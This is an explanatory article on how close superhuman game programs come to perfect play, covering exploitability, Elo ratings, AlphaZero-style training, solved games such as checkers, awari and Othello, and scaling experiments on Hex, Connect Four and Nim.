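# How far superhuman game-playing programs are from optimal play

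## Optimal play and the ways to measure distance from it

Computer programs play chess, shogi, Go and two-player poker better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and the poker program Libratus beat a group of leading professionals a year later. These wins do not show how close the programs come to perfect play. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that John von Neumann founded to study such contests, defines optimal play exactly for every finite game between two players with opposed interests.

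People often take a long record of victories as evidence that a program plays close to optimally. Many theorems in game theory describe optimal or very nearly optimal players, and they apply to a real program only if it is close enough to optimal. Whether the victories are good evidence and whether the theorems apply both depend on how we measure distance from optimal play, and the available measures sometimes give different results.

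### Game value and perfect play

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. A strategy gives a move, or probabilities for choosing among several moves, for every situation a player might face. Let u(s, t) be the first player's average result when the first player uses strategy s and the second uses strategy t.

Suppose the first player had to reveal her strategy in advance, and the second player could study it and pick the reply that hurts her most. She would choose the s whose worst case is least bad. Now suppose that he had to reveal his strategy instead. It looks as though she should do better this way round, since she has the last word. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that, with best choices on both sides, she does not:

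v = maxₛ minₜ u(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u(s, t)

The number v is the game value, the result each side can guarantee when both play perfectly.

A best response to a fixed strategy is one that wins the most against it. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee the game value, which makes them far more useful than equilibria in other kinds of game. Johanson (2016) explains in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, a thesis on computer poker, that if the players alternate seats, an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who has read the whole strategy beforehand and has unlimited computing power.

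Chess and Go hide nothing from either player, so in principle one can find the value of every position by working backwards from finished games. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins, and otherwise a draw. Perfect play means choosing only moves that keep this value, and it does not require randomness. In poker, the players hold hidden cards. A player who bets only strong hands gives them away, so an optimal strategy has to mix its actions in the right proportions, and the game value is an average number of chips per hand.

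Nobody has done the backward calculation for the opening position in chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) remark in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that its value is commonly believed to be a draw, but this has not been proved.

A game is solved when somebody has proved its value, though a solution may provide more than that. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. *Solving Games* uses the example of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. John Nash proved in 1949 that the first player wins on a board of any size. The usual argument is that if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that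 strategy herself, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. This argument doesn't show how to win. A weak solution also gives a strategy that secures the value from the start of the game, and a strong solution does this for every legal position.

Grading every move a program makes requires a strong solution, or at least exact values for the part of the game under study. A weak solution only has to cover positions that can arise when its own strategy is followed, and a program that plays differently will soon reach positions that the solution may not cover.

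### Exploitability

Once the value is defined, the natural measure of a strategy's distance from the optimum is the amount by which it can fall short. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses to its best response, compared with the game value:

exploitability of s = v − minₜ u(s, t)

It is zero for an optimal strategy and positive for any other. Many games favour one seat over the other, so researchers usually let the best response play from both seats and average its winnings:

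exploitability = ½ × (best response's winnings in seat 1 + best response's winnings in seat 2)

The game value cancels out of this second version, because any advantage the rules give one seat is an equal disadvantage for the other. Johanson and *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) both point out that one can therefore measure how far a strategy is from optimal in a game that nobody has solved. Finding a best response to one fixed strategy also takes much less work than finding an equilibrium, but the standard method still has to visit every position in the game, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ of them.

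When a program's exploitability can't be computed exactly, it can often be bounded from below. A best response does at least as well as any other opponent, so if some opponent wins more than the game value against the program, the excess is a lower bound on its exploitability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses trained opponents in this way. A failed attack does not prove that the program has no weakness, because the attacker may not have been good enough to find it.

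Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Let the loser pay the winner one point, with nothing changing hands in a tie. The game value is 0, and the only optimal strategy is to make each throw a third of the time. Now take a player who throws rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. The possible replies do as follows:

| Opponent's reply | Wins | Loses | Average gain per game |
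|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Always paper is the best response, and the exploitability of the 40/30/30 player is 0.1 points per game.

A match against the equilibrium player would not reveal this player's flaw. Whatever he throws, the equilibrium player is equally likely to win, tie or lose, so his expected result is exactly 0, and any lead after a million games would be noise. Timbers and colleagues note that a player who always throws rock would also break even against the equilibrium player, although his exploitability is 1, the worst possible. A match against a perfect opponent therefore cannot distinguish a perfect player from the most exploitable one in this game.

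Matches against weak opponents can also mislead because a player's winnings depend on the opponents' flaws as well as the player's own. Against someone who always throws rock, the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average, while always throwing paper wins every game. But always throwing paper also has an exploitability of 1. An equilibrium strategy is defensive, and a player who departs from it to punish an opponent's habits takes on risk, which Johanson describes as a trade-off between safety and profit.

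### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

The player in the example made only throws that the equilibrium player also makes, but in the wrong proportions. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models at poker against a program close to equilibrium, calls this a frequency mistake and separates it from the more ordinary value mistake. A frequency mistake is taking an action from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely, and it loses nothing until an opponent notices and adapts. A value mistake is taking an action that an equilibrium strategy never takes and that loses something even against an equilibrium player.

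Rock-paper-scissors has no value mistakes, so we learn little about a player from matches against a perfect opponent. Real games such as poker have both value mistakes and frequency mistakes. Folding an excellent hand in poker is a value mistake, and any competent opponent profits from it without knowing anything about the player. Bluffing slightly too often with the right sort of hand is a frequency mistake.

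Timbers and colleagues measured how much a match can understate a player's exploitability. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train a player at Leduc poker, a miniature poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. It then played 1,024 games against a strategy very close to equilibrium, with an exploitability of about 0.00001, and lost 0.72 units per game. Against the exact best response, which the researchers could compute because the game is so small, it would have lost about 2.4. The match loss was therefore roughly 30% of the maximum. For a player trained in the same way at the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the figure was 87%, so no constant factor converts match losses into exploitability.

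Move frequencies do not matter in chess and Go. A player who always picks the same value-keeping move in a given position gives nothing away, and every real mistake is a value mistake. Even so, a match against a perfect opponent would not necessarily expose all of a program's faults. A perfect player punishes errors that occur, but by the definition above it has no reason to steer the game toward them. If six moves in a position all keep the draw, all six count as perfect, even if one of them leads to a type of position that the program handles badly. Drawing a thousand games against a perfect chess player would be impressive, but the program could still have a losing line that the perfect player never happened to enter and that the best response would enter every time.

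### Why exploitability is coarse in chess and Go

In poker, exploitability can vary by small amounts. A small weakness loses a fraction of a chip per hand and a larger one loses more, so the measure can track gradual improvement. Chess has only three results, and Go under most rules has two. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, and an opponent has even one line of play that beats it, the best response follows that line and wins every game. Timbers and colleagues conclude that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line is as exploitable as a program that resigns at once, and both get the worst possible score.

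The number of points a program gives up per game depends on whether an opponent can reliably reach the positions where it errs. Suppose that chess is a draw, that a draw is worth half a point, and that a program turns a drawn position into a lost one on one move in a thousand. If these errors occur at random, a program that makes 60 moves in a game has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of making at least one, and it gives up about 0.03 points per game against an opponent who never misses a win. If the errors always occur in particular positions, and an opponent knows how to force one of them, the program loses every game and gives up the full half point. That is about seventeen times as much, with the same error rate over ordinary games.

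Exploitability is therefore a harsh test in these games. It correctly measures what a program can guarantee, but it can't distinguish a nearly perfect program from a mediocre one when both have a weakness somewhere. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how hard the weakness is to find, for example by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. Wang and colleagues likewise report how much compute their attacks used, along with the win rates.

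Researchers also measure play by individual moves instead of whole games. One such measure is the error rate, the share of moves that change the value of the position, for example from a win to a draw. Counting these errors requires the exact value before and after each move, which limits the method to small games and to endings with few pieces. The result depends a good deal on the choice of positions. Every legal move in a lost position keeps the value, so a sample full of lost positions will make any player look accurate. The error rate also gives the same weight to an error that an opponent can force in every game as to one that will never come up.

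In Go, errors can also be measured in points, because a count of points at the end of the game decides the winner. The measure is the number of points a move loses compared with the best move available. It is much finer than win or loss, and it detects errors too small to change who wins. However, a program may not be designed to maximise its score. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, estimated and maximised its probability of winning, according to Silver and colleagues. Such a program does not favour a ten-point win over a one-point win, and when it is ahead it can give up points without risking the win. Points lost may therefore overstate its distance from perfect play, at least if perfect play only requires it to keep the win.

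### Elo ratings

Most of what people know about the strength of programs comes from ratings. An Elo rating is a number fitted to game results so that rating differences predict expected scores, with a draw counting as half a win. In the version that Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, set out, a player A with rating r_A has the following expected score against a player B with rating r_B:

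E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

If two players are rated 2800 and 2600, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76. Over a hundred games that means 76 points, which might be 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, typically 16 or 32. With K at 16, the 2800 player would lose about 12 rating points after a defeat.

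The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding a thousand to every rating would leave its predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero or top. A perfect player would have some rating in any given pool of opponents, but the formula doesn't determine what it would be. Ratings are also an imperfect summary of strength. Most obviously, rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, even though each always beats one of the others and loses to the other.

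### How AlphaZero and similar programs choose moves

Many of the strongest programs in Go, and some in chess, descend from AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The part that produces the move probabilities is called the policy network. It can play on its own by choosing the most probable move, but the full program adds tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. In the procedure Silver and colleagues describe, each simulation runs forward from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability from the policy network, that have led to good estimates so far, and that the search has not yet tried often. After all the simulations, the program plays the move it visited most.

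The network learns through self-play, which means it trains on games against copies of itself. It starts with random settings and is given only the rules. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. After the games, the training procedure adjusted the policy network to better match the search's choices, and the result estimate to better match the actual results. The improved network then guided the next round of games, and training for chess continued for 44 million games. The same method works for other games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

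Anyone running the program can change how much it searches, so one network can play at many strengths. An estimate of how far AlphaZero is from optimal play means little without the number of simulations it used.

Theory gives some reason to hope that self-play leads to optimal play. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and that exploits which are easy to find tend to come up in training, where the program can learn to stop them. The proofs do not cover real programs, which have networks of limited size and train for a limited time. Wang and colleagues take it as certain that Go programs have weak spots, because optimal play in so complex a game is infeasible to compute. They treat how hard those weak spots are to find as the open question.

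### What "superhuman" means

In this field a superhuman program is one that beats the best humans in normal matches. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *AI Finds A Way* of superhuman performance in board and video games "as measured against top professionals". Sometimes the evidence is indirect. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero at chess against another program, Stockfish, at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. The leading chess programs had been above human level for years, so this result was enough to show that AlphaZero was superhuman.

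Calling a program superhuman compares it with certain people, under certain conditions of time and hardware, and does not measure its distance from optimal play. The best humans may themselves be far from perfect play, so a program could beat them easily and still be far from it. The comparison is also somewhat loose. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), which defines a hypothetical superhuman player of all games by comparison with people, allows for "a degree of subjectivity" in the definition. Comparing a program with other programs instead does not help much, because their distance from optimal play is also unknown.

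Johanson treats beating professionals and playing optimally as separate goals, and argues that a program can exceed human ability without coming close to optimal behaviour. He notes that in chess, a fast and accurate rule for judging positions, combined with a deep search, may be enough for superhuman but still suboptimal play.

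## Games solved from the opening position

Researchers have computed the value of the starting position for a few games, and for some of these, the value of every other position too. This lets them check each move in a champion program's games and count the mistakes.

### How a proof of game value works

Programmers call the backward half of the work retrograde analysis. In checkers (8×8 draughts), a position with one piece is a win for whoever owns the piece. The computer then lists all positions with two pieces. Each move from one of these leads either to another two-piece position or, after a capture, to a one-piece position with a known value. The computer works backwards from the known values until it can find no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. It then repeats the process for three pieces, then four. The results are exact, but the computer has to evaluate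 every position, including those that no sensible game would reach. The number of positions also grows fast, from about 7 million with four pieces to 406 billion with eight.

The forward search starts from the opening and can skip almost all lines of play. To prove that the first player can get at least a draw, we need only one good move at each of her turns, but we have to answer every legal move her opponent could make. If each player always has b moves and the game lasts d turns, there are b^d possible games, but the proof only has to follow about b^(d/2) of them. With eight moves per turn and ten turns, that is 32,768 lines of play instead of about a billion. Proving that a game is a draw takes two such searches, one for each player.

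Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, estimated on this basis that a proof for checkers might need as few as 10⁹ of the roughly 10¹⁸ positions that could plausibly arise. They added that the hard part is identifying those positions. A strong ordinary program helps because its preferred move is usually a good candidate for the single move that the proof needs. A bad choice wastes search time but doesn't invalidate the proof, since a forward line counts only once it reaches positions whose values the backward calculation has already settled.

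### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. A team at the University of Alberta began computing its endgames in 1989 and had the value of every position with up to eight pieces by 1996. They then stopped because the rest was too hard. When they resumed in 2001, newer computers repeated those seven years of work in a month. By 2005 they had the values of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and they moved their computers to the forward search, using about fifty on average in the project's final year. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw.

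One program, the manager, stored the proof tree and chose which positions to examine. It sent these to other computers, which ran Chinook, the team's champion checkers program, to estimate who was ahead, and then a second program to search for a proof. At first the manager treated any position with a sufficiently lopsided estimate as a win. Once the proof was complete under that assumption, it raised the threshold and worked on the positions that no longer qualified, repeating this until no assumptions were left.

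*Solving Checkers* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2005) describes the proof for a single opening, the White Doctor. The provisional argument took a month and the full proof about another year, partly because the team had to correct an error. Most of the effort went into positions that experts would have considered already decided, because the losing side could always give up pieces to delay the end, and the proof had to cover those moves. Chinook's estimates of positions were also occasionally wrong.

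The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. The team optimistically estimated that a forward search without endgame databases would have needed about 10²¹, and a backward calculation alone would have had to cover all 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The forced-capture rule helped a good deal because it takes pieces off the board quickly, so lines of play soon lead to positions in the databases.

Checkers is only weakly solved. The resulting program cannot lose from the start of the game with either colour, but if its opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not include the winning reply.

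### Chinook before and after the proof

Chinook was superhuman long before 2007. In 1992 it lost a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, with two wins, four losses and 33 draws. Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in four decades. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws, and by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player. Schaeffer and Lake reported that it had lost only one of its most recent 242 games, nearly all against grandmasters, and they considered checkers solved in practice if not in theory.

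Chinook also drew one of those games from a lost position, so it made a value mistake in at least two of the 242. It may have made other such mistakes that its opponents did not exploit.

The growing databases exposed some of Chinook's older mistakes. In a 1990 game against Tinsley, with eighteen pieces still on the board, Chinook moved a piece from g1 to h2 on its tenth move. Tinsley said at once, "You're going to regret that," and Chinook resigned on move 36. A few years later, with larger databases and deeper search, the program could prove that this move lost and that another would have drawn. The team worked back from the end of the game, proving first that the position at move 36 was lost, then the one at move 35, and so on.

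Chinook's opening knowledge came mostly from published human analysis. By 1996 its library held 60,000 positions, and computer checking had found hundreds of errors in the books. Chinook had already lost a game in the 1992 match because of an error in the library, according to Schaeffer's slides *One Jump Ahead*. But human analysts did very well on the White Doctor opening. *Solving Checkers* compares the proof with 428 positions from a standard manual and finds no disagreement, although the proof did not reach some of these positions and gave only a bound for others.

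*Checkers Is Solved* gives no error rate for Chinook, and a weak solution is a poor basis for estimating one. For eleven of the nineteen openings examined, the proof shows that Black cannot win but not whether Black can draw.

Chinook also improved its results by choosing among draws, a skill that the definition of perfect play leaves out. Most programs gave every draw the same score, but Chinook scored draws from −1/12 to +1/3 of a piece, preferring those in which the opponent was more likely to make a mistake. Schaeffer and Lake report that this turned several drawn tournament games into wins. A program can therefore improve its record without getting any closer to perfect play.

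### Awari

Awari, an African mancala game, is strongly solved, so it allows the count that checkers does not. Each player owns a row of six pits, and every pit starts with four stones. On each turn, a player empties one of her pits and drops the stones one at a time into the pits that follow. If the last stone brings an opposing pit to two or three stones, she captures them. Whoever captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins.

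Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, used backward calculation alone. They ran 144 processors for 51 hours and obtained the exact final score from each of 889 billion positions. The game is a draw, as experts had expected. However, three replies to the opening move F4 hold the draw, where experts had believed only one did, and some openings with a good reputation lose.

Romein and Bal then examined the eight games that Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion standard, had played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad in London. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although people had expected nearly optimal play.

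These figures come from the moves the programs made in those eight games, including moves from their prepared opening books, some of which were wrong as early as the third move. The figures leave out the endgame because each game stopped when it reached a position with 34 stones or fewer, for which both programs had exact databases. Counting the remaining moves would have raised both percentages. A move counted as wrong if it gave up even one stone, whether or not this changed who was winning.

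Marvin lost 0.27 stones per move on average, and Softwari 0.25. Only 18% of Marvin's moves and 13% of Softwari's were wrong, so the average wrong move lost Marvin about 1.5 stones (0.27 ÷ 0.18) and Softwari about 1.9 (0.25 ÷ 0.13). Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to the database by about 27–21. Despite the narrow margin, a program that usually finishes with 21 stones will lose nearly every game.

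Marvin nevertheless won the match by 4.5 to 3.5. In the deciding game it made 13 wrong moves and still won, because Softwari drew level three times and fell behind again each time. In the first game the exact value went from a one-stone advantage for Marvin to a two-stone advantage for Softwari, then back to a two-stone advantage for Marvin, which won 25–23. A match only compares the two players' errors with each other. Marvin won this one despite being the less accurate player by either measure, though over eight games that could easily be luck.

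The errors were also unevenly spread. Two of the eight games contained no mistakes by either side and ended in draws after about ten moves each. If mistakes had occurred at random at the average rates, the chance of both programs playing ten correct moves would have been about 3% (0.82¹⁰ × 0.87¹⁰). In one of the two games, opening books supplied more than half the moves. So the programs probably played some familiar lines perfectly and chose correct moves less often than their 82% and 87% averages in the long, complicated games.

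Both programs are more than 25 years old, and one built today would presumably do better. Anyone can test this against the full solution, which is free to download as Romein's *Awari game score database* (2024).

### Connect Four and Othello

In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved it in 1988, within about two weeks of each other, showing that the first player wins by starting in the centre. Later programs could solve any position on demand, which already amounted to a strong solution. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced a complete table of wins, draws and losses. The program handles large sets of positions at once by representing them as compact logical formulas, and it took 47 hours on one processor core.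 Böck also confirmed that if the second player holds out as long as possible, the first player wins with the 41st of 42 discs.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) both compare trained players with this solution, using a fast solver by Pascal Pons. The solver gives the value of a position and how quickly the winner can finish, so a move can be judged by whether it keeps the game value or by whether it leads to the quickest win. A move that wins in fifteen turns when a win in five was available is perfect play by the first standard but a mistake by the second.

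Othello is far larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. Players trap and flip each other's discs, and the one with more discs at the end wins. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) weakly solves the game and finds that it is a draw. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 essentially different positions with 50 empty squares, about ten moves into the game, and ran Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, on each for ten seconds, or longer if the result was close. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of these positions for which Edax's predictions, if all correct, would prove that the opening position is a draw. Checking the predictions meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions, with 36 empty squares, and every prediction was correct.

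This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about Edax's play than the awari figures are about Marvin's and Softwari's. The 2,587 positions are less than 0.1% of those at that depth, and Takizawa used Edax's evaluations to select them. Edax was also predicting the value of each position, and it could get that right and still choose a wrong move later under tournament time limits.

Some positions that Edax had scored as lopsided took surprisingly long to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's quick evaluation has large systematic errors, especially in positions unlikely to come up in real games. Ordinary matches would rarely reveal such errors.

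As in checkers, the solution guarantees only that its program never loses from the opening position. The program may still fail to take advantage of a blunder. Takizawa suggested the name "semi-strong" for a solution that always finds the best move even after an opponent's mistake, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives one for 6×6 Othello. Such a solution would be enough to grade any program's games against a perfect opponent. It would not cover every game between two fallible programs, because those games can reach positions that arise only after both sides have made mistakes.

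### The size of solved games

| Game | Positions | Value | Solution | Strong programs checked against exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | 8.9 × 10¹¹ | Draw | Strong | Marvin and Softwari, every move before the endgame in eight games |
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | First player wins | Strong | Trained players in research experiments |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | Weak | Chinook, in individual games only |
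| Othello | About 10²⁸ | Draw | Weak | Edax, on the value of 2,587 positions |

Experts correctly guessed that awari, checkers and Othello were draws before anyone proved it, and the common belief that chess is a draw may well be right too. But knowing the value of the opening position is much easier than playing correctly from it. The awari programs started from a position everyone believed was drawn, yet about one in six of their combined moves was a mistake.

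Other recently solved games are also small. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers a game with 15.8 million possible starting deals, and solving it took 92 minutes on 20 processor cores. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) adds values for some small Go boards.

The difficulty of solving a game depends on how hard it is to find good moves, as well as on the number of positions. Schaeffer and Lake put Go-Moku, a form of five-in-a-row, at 10¹⁰⁵ positions, but Allis and colleagues solved it in the early 1990s because good moves are comparatively easy to find. Chess has far fewer positions, an estimated 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰, but good moves are hard to find. *Checkers Is Solved* predicted that chess would stay unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa thinks chess might be the next major game to be solved, but that solving it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster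 computers.

Exact error counts over whole games exist only where computers can exhaust the game or where it has shortcuts, and applying those error rates to chess or Go is risky. In awari, the programs had perfect information once 14 of the 48 stones had left the board. Chess programs have exact tables only for endings with a few pieces and rely on estimates for nearly the whole game. This gives them more chances to err, but their estimates may be much better than those of an awari program from 2000. Still, the awari programs show that two programs can play at world-champion level, with part of the game already solved for them, and lose about a quarter of a stone per move.

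## Trained players in small games with a known answer

The awari count covered two finished programs. Researchers who train their own players on a small game can learn more, because they can stop the training at any point, change the size of the network, and measure each time how far the player still is from perfect play. Players reach perfect play within hours in some games but hardly get closer to it in others, including one game whose perfect strategy can be stated in a sentence.

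### Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different points in training. On each board size, every copy played every other copy 1,024 times, half with each colour. Jones used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each copy.

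Jones compared the networks with MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set MoHex's rating to zero so that a network's rating would measure its distance from perfect play. A network rated −50, which Jones counts as almost perfect, would win about 43% of its games against MoHex. The best networks won about half of 128 games against it.

Jones then took the best rating that any network reached for each amount of training compute. On every board size, the curve starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line as compute multiplies, and flattens again at zero, where no further improvement is possible. The fitted line for the climb is

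Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points. Each step up in board size costs 430 points, and winning them back takes about seven times the compute (10^(430/510)). On the 9×9 board the line reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the fastest training run took a little under three hours on one graphics card.

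A player with twice its opponent's compute is rated about 154 Elo points higher and wins 71% of the games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. In a toy model where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, the player with twice the compute also wins two thirds of the time. Jones suggests that playing Hex might amount to picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size grows with compute, but allows that the match may be a coincidence.

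Curves fitted to results on the small boards predicted results on the larger ones well, and the predictions improved with each board size added. If the trend continued, perfect play on a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much compute as on 9×9. Jones stopped at 9×9 because MoHex cannot play perfectly on anything larger.

These ratings are for networks that search 64 nodes per move. On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times the training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until no search was left.

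### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players place pieces on a 6×6 board, rotate one quarter of it after each placement, and try to line up five. Ratings again rose by a steady amount, about 350 points, for each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Ten times the compute added about 220 points in both games, less than half of the gain in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they mention the different games and network designs as possible reasons.

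In Connect Four, the curve flattened when the networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, which means an expected score of about 49% against it. The Pentago curve also flattened, but its reference player was only close to perfect. That player took its moves from an exact database until the 18th move, and then from the best trained network with ten times the usual search.

Neumann and Gros also compared the Connect Four networks, without search, with the solver on positions from games of random moves. The networks' move probabilities were far from the solver's at every size, and the smallest networks did worse than a player that gives every legal move the same probability. The networks' estimates of the result barely depended on size. The test was harsh because it accepted only the quickest win or the slowest loss as correct, and because the networks lacked the 300 simulations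 per move that could correct their mistakes in matches. Still, the networks that nearly matched a perfect player from the opening position evaluated unfamiliar positions poorly.

By the quickest-win standard, the plain AlphaZero player in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* agreed with the solver on 78.5% of moves in 60 games against itself and made at least one mistake in every game. Agreement fell to 58.9% on 56 positions reached by random moves. The first mistake often came on the opening move, where only the centre column wins, so at least some of the mistakes were value mistakes and not just slow wins. The same method can evidently end up at quite different distances from perfect play in the same game.

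Neumann and Gros also found that the best network size grows steadily with the compute available. If their relation held for chess and Go, AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero could have become stronger with the same training compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. They caution that the relation may not hold for such different games.

### Common positions, rare positions and larger networks that do worse

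Every game of self-play starts from the same position, so in training a network sees the first few positions constantly and most later ones once or never. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted the positions in training games and found that their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The n-th most common position appears roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the thousandth appears about a thousandth as often as the first. Games of random moves show nearly the same pattern, which suggests that it comes from the way games branch rather than from strategy.

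The networks learned the most common positions first. In Connect Four, their estimates of the result became less accurate as positions became rarer. This is surprising because the rare positions come late in the game, when few moves remain and a conventional solver finds the result much faster. Larger networks made smaller errors throughout.

In Oware and checkers, however, ratings rose with network size only up to a point, then fell. Oware is essentially the game that Romein and Bal solved under the name awari. Oware networks with other training settings reached higher ratings, so the networks had not reached perfect play.

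Neumann and Gros attribute the problem to the endings. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games reach the same nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The largest Oware networks evaluated these endings better than smaller networks did but evaluated openings worse. Their error on openings fell early in training and later rose again, as if they had forgotten what they had learned. The improvement on endings doesn't make up for the loss on openings, because even a short search can handle a nearly empty board.

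The evidence for this explanation is a correlation that is clearer in Oware than in checkers. In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros had suspected that the cause was how the program fed Oware positions to the network, as counts of seeds instead of yes-or-no entries. They fixed a similar failure in a toy problem by replacing the network that generated the training games only when a new one proved stronger. The Oware study also measured errors against the results of the networks' own games, not against the exact database, so we can't tell from it how far any of these players were from perfect play.

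### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. A player may take any number from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To play perfectly, write the heap sizes in binary and leave every column with an even number of ones. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
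| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 5 (odd) |

Three columns have an odd number of ones, so the player to move can win. Only the heap of 9 has a one in the eights column, so the move has to come from that heap. Flipping its digits in the three odd columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the winning move is to take 7 counters. Every column is now even, and any move by the opponent changes at least one digit in one heap, which makes some column odd. The first player can always make every column even again, and is therefore the one who reaches the empty board, where every column is even.

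Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The network's evaluation of who was winning was correct in about 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. Its preferred moves with seven heaps were also hardly better than random. Seven-heap Nim has only 645,120 positions, compared with trillions in Connect Four.

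Zhou and Riis also rated each version of the program against its predecessors. By this measure, the seven-heap player improved for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, even though its judgement of positions stayed near chance. A flat rating curve can therefore mean that a player has reached perfect play, as in Hex, or that it has stopped learning, and ratings within a group of related players cannot distinguish the two.

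Even the five-heap program failed on the position in the table. Its policy network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 counters from the heap of 9, which loses. Because the search favours moves that the policy network rates as probable, it tried the winning move only once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. The program could still play the opening well, giving the winning move a probability of 97.9% from the starting position.

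Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an expert if it finds the right move in every position. Their extreme example is Nim with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. A player can quickly become a champion by memorising only the opening move, but to be an expert it has to tell whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even, however many there are.

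Networks have difficulty with odd-or-even questions because these have no useful partial answers. We can still judge fairly well who is ahead in Go with one corner of the board covered, but with one heap covered in Nim we can tell almost nothing. Networks learn by strengthening patterns that are somewhat right, and a rule that counts most of the heaps correctly is no better than a guess. Self-play makes this worse because the program labels every position with the winner of the game it came from. Early in training it often loses won positions, so many of the early labels are wrong.

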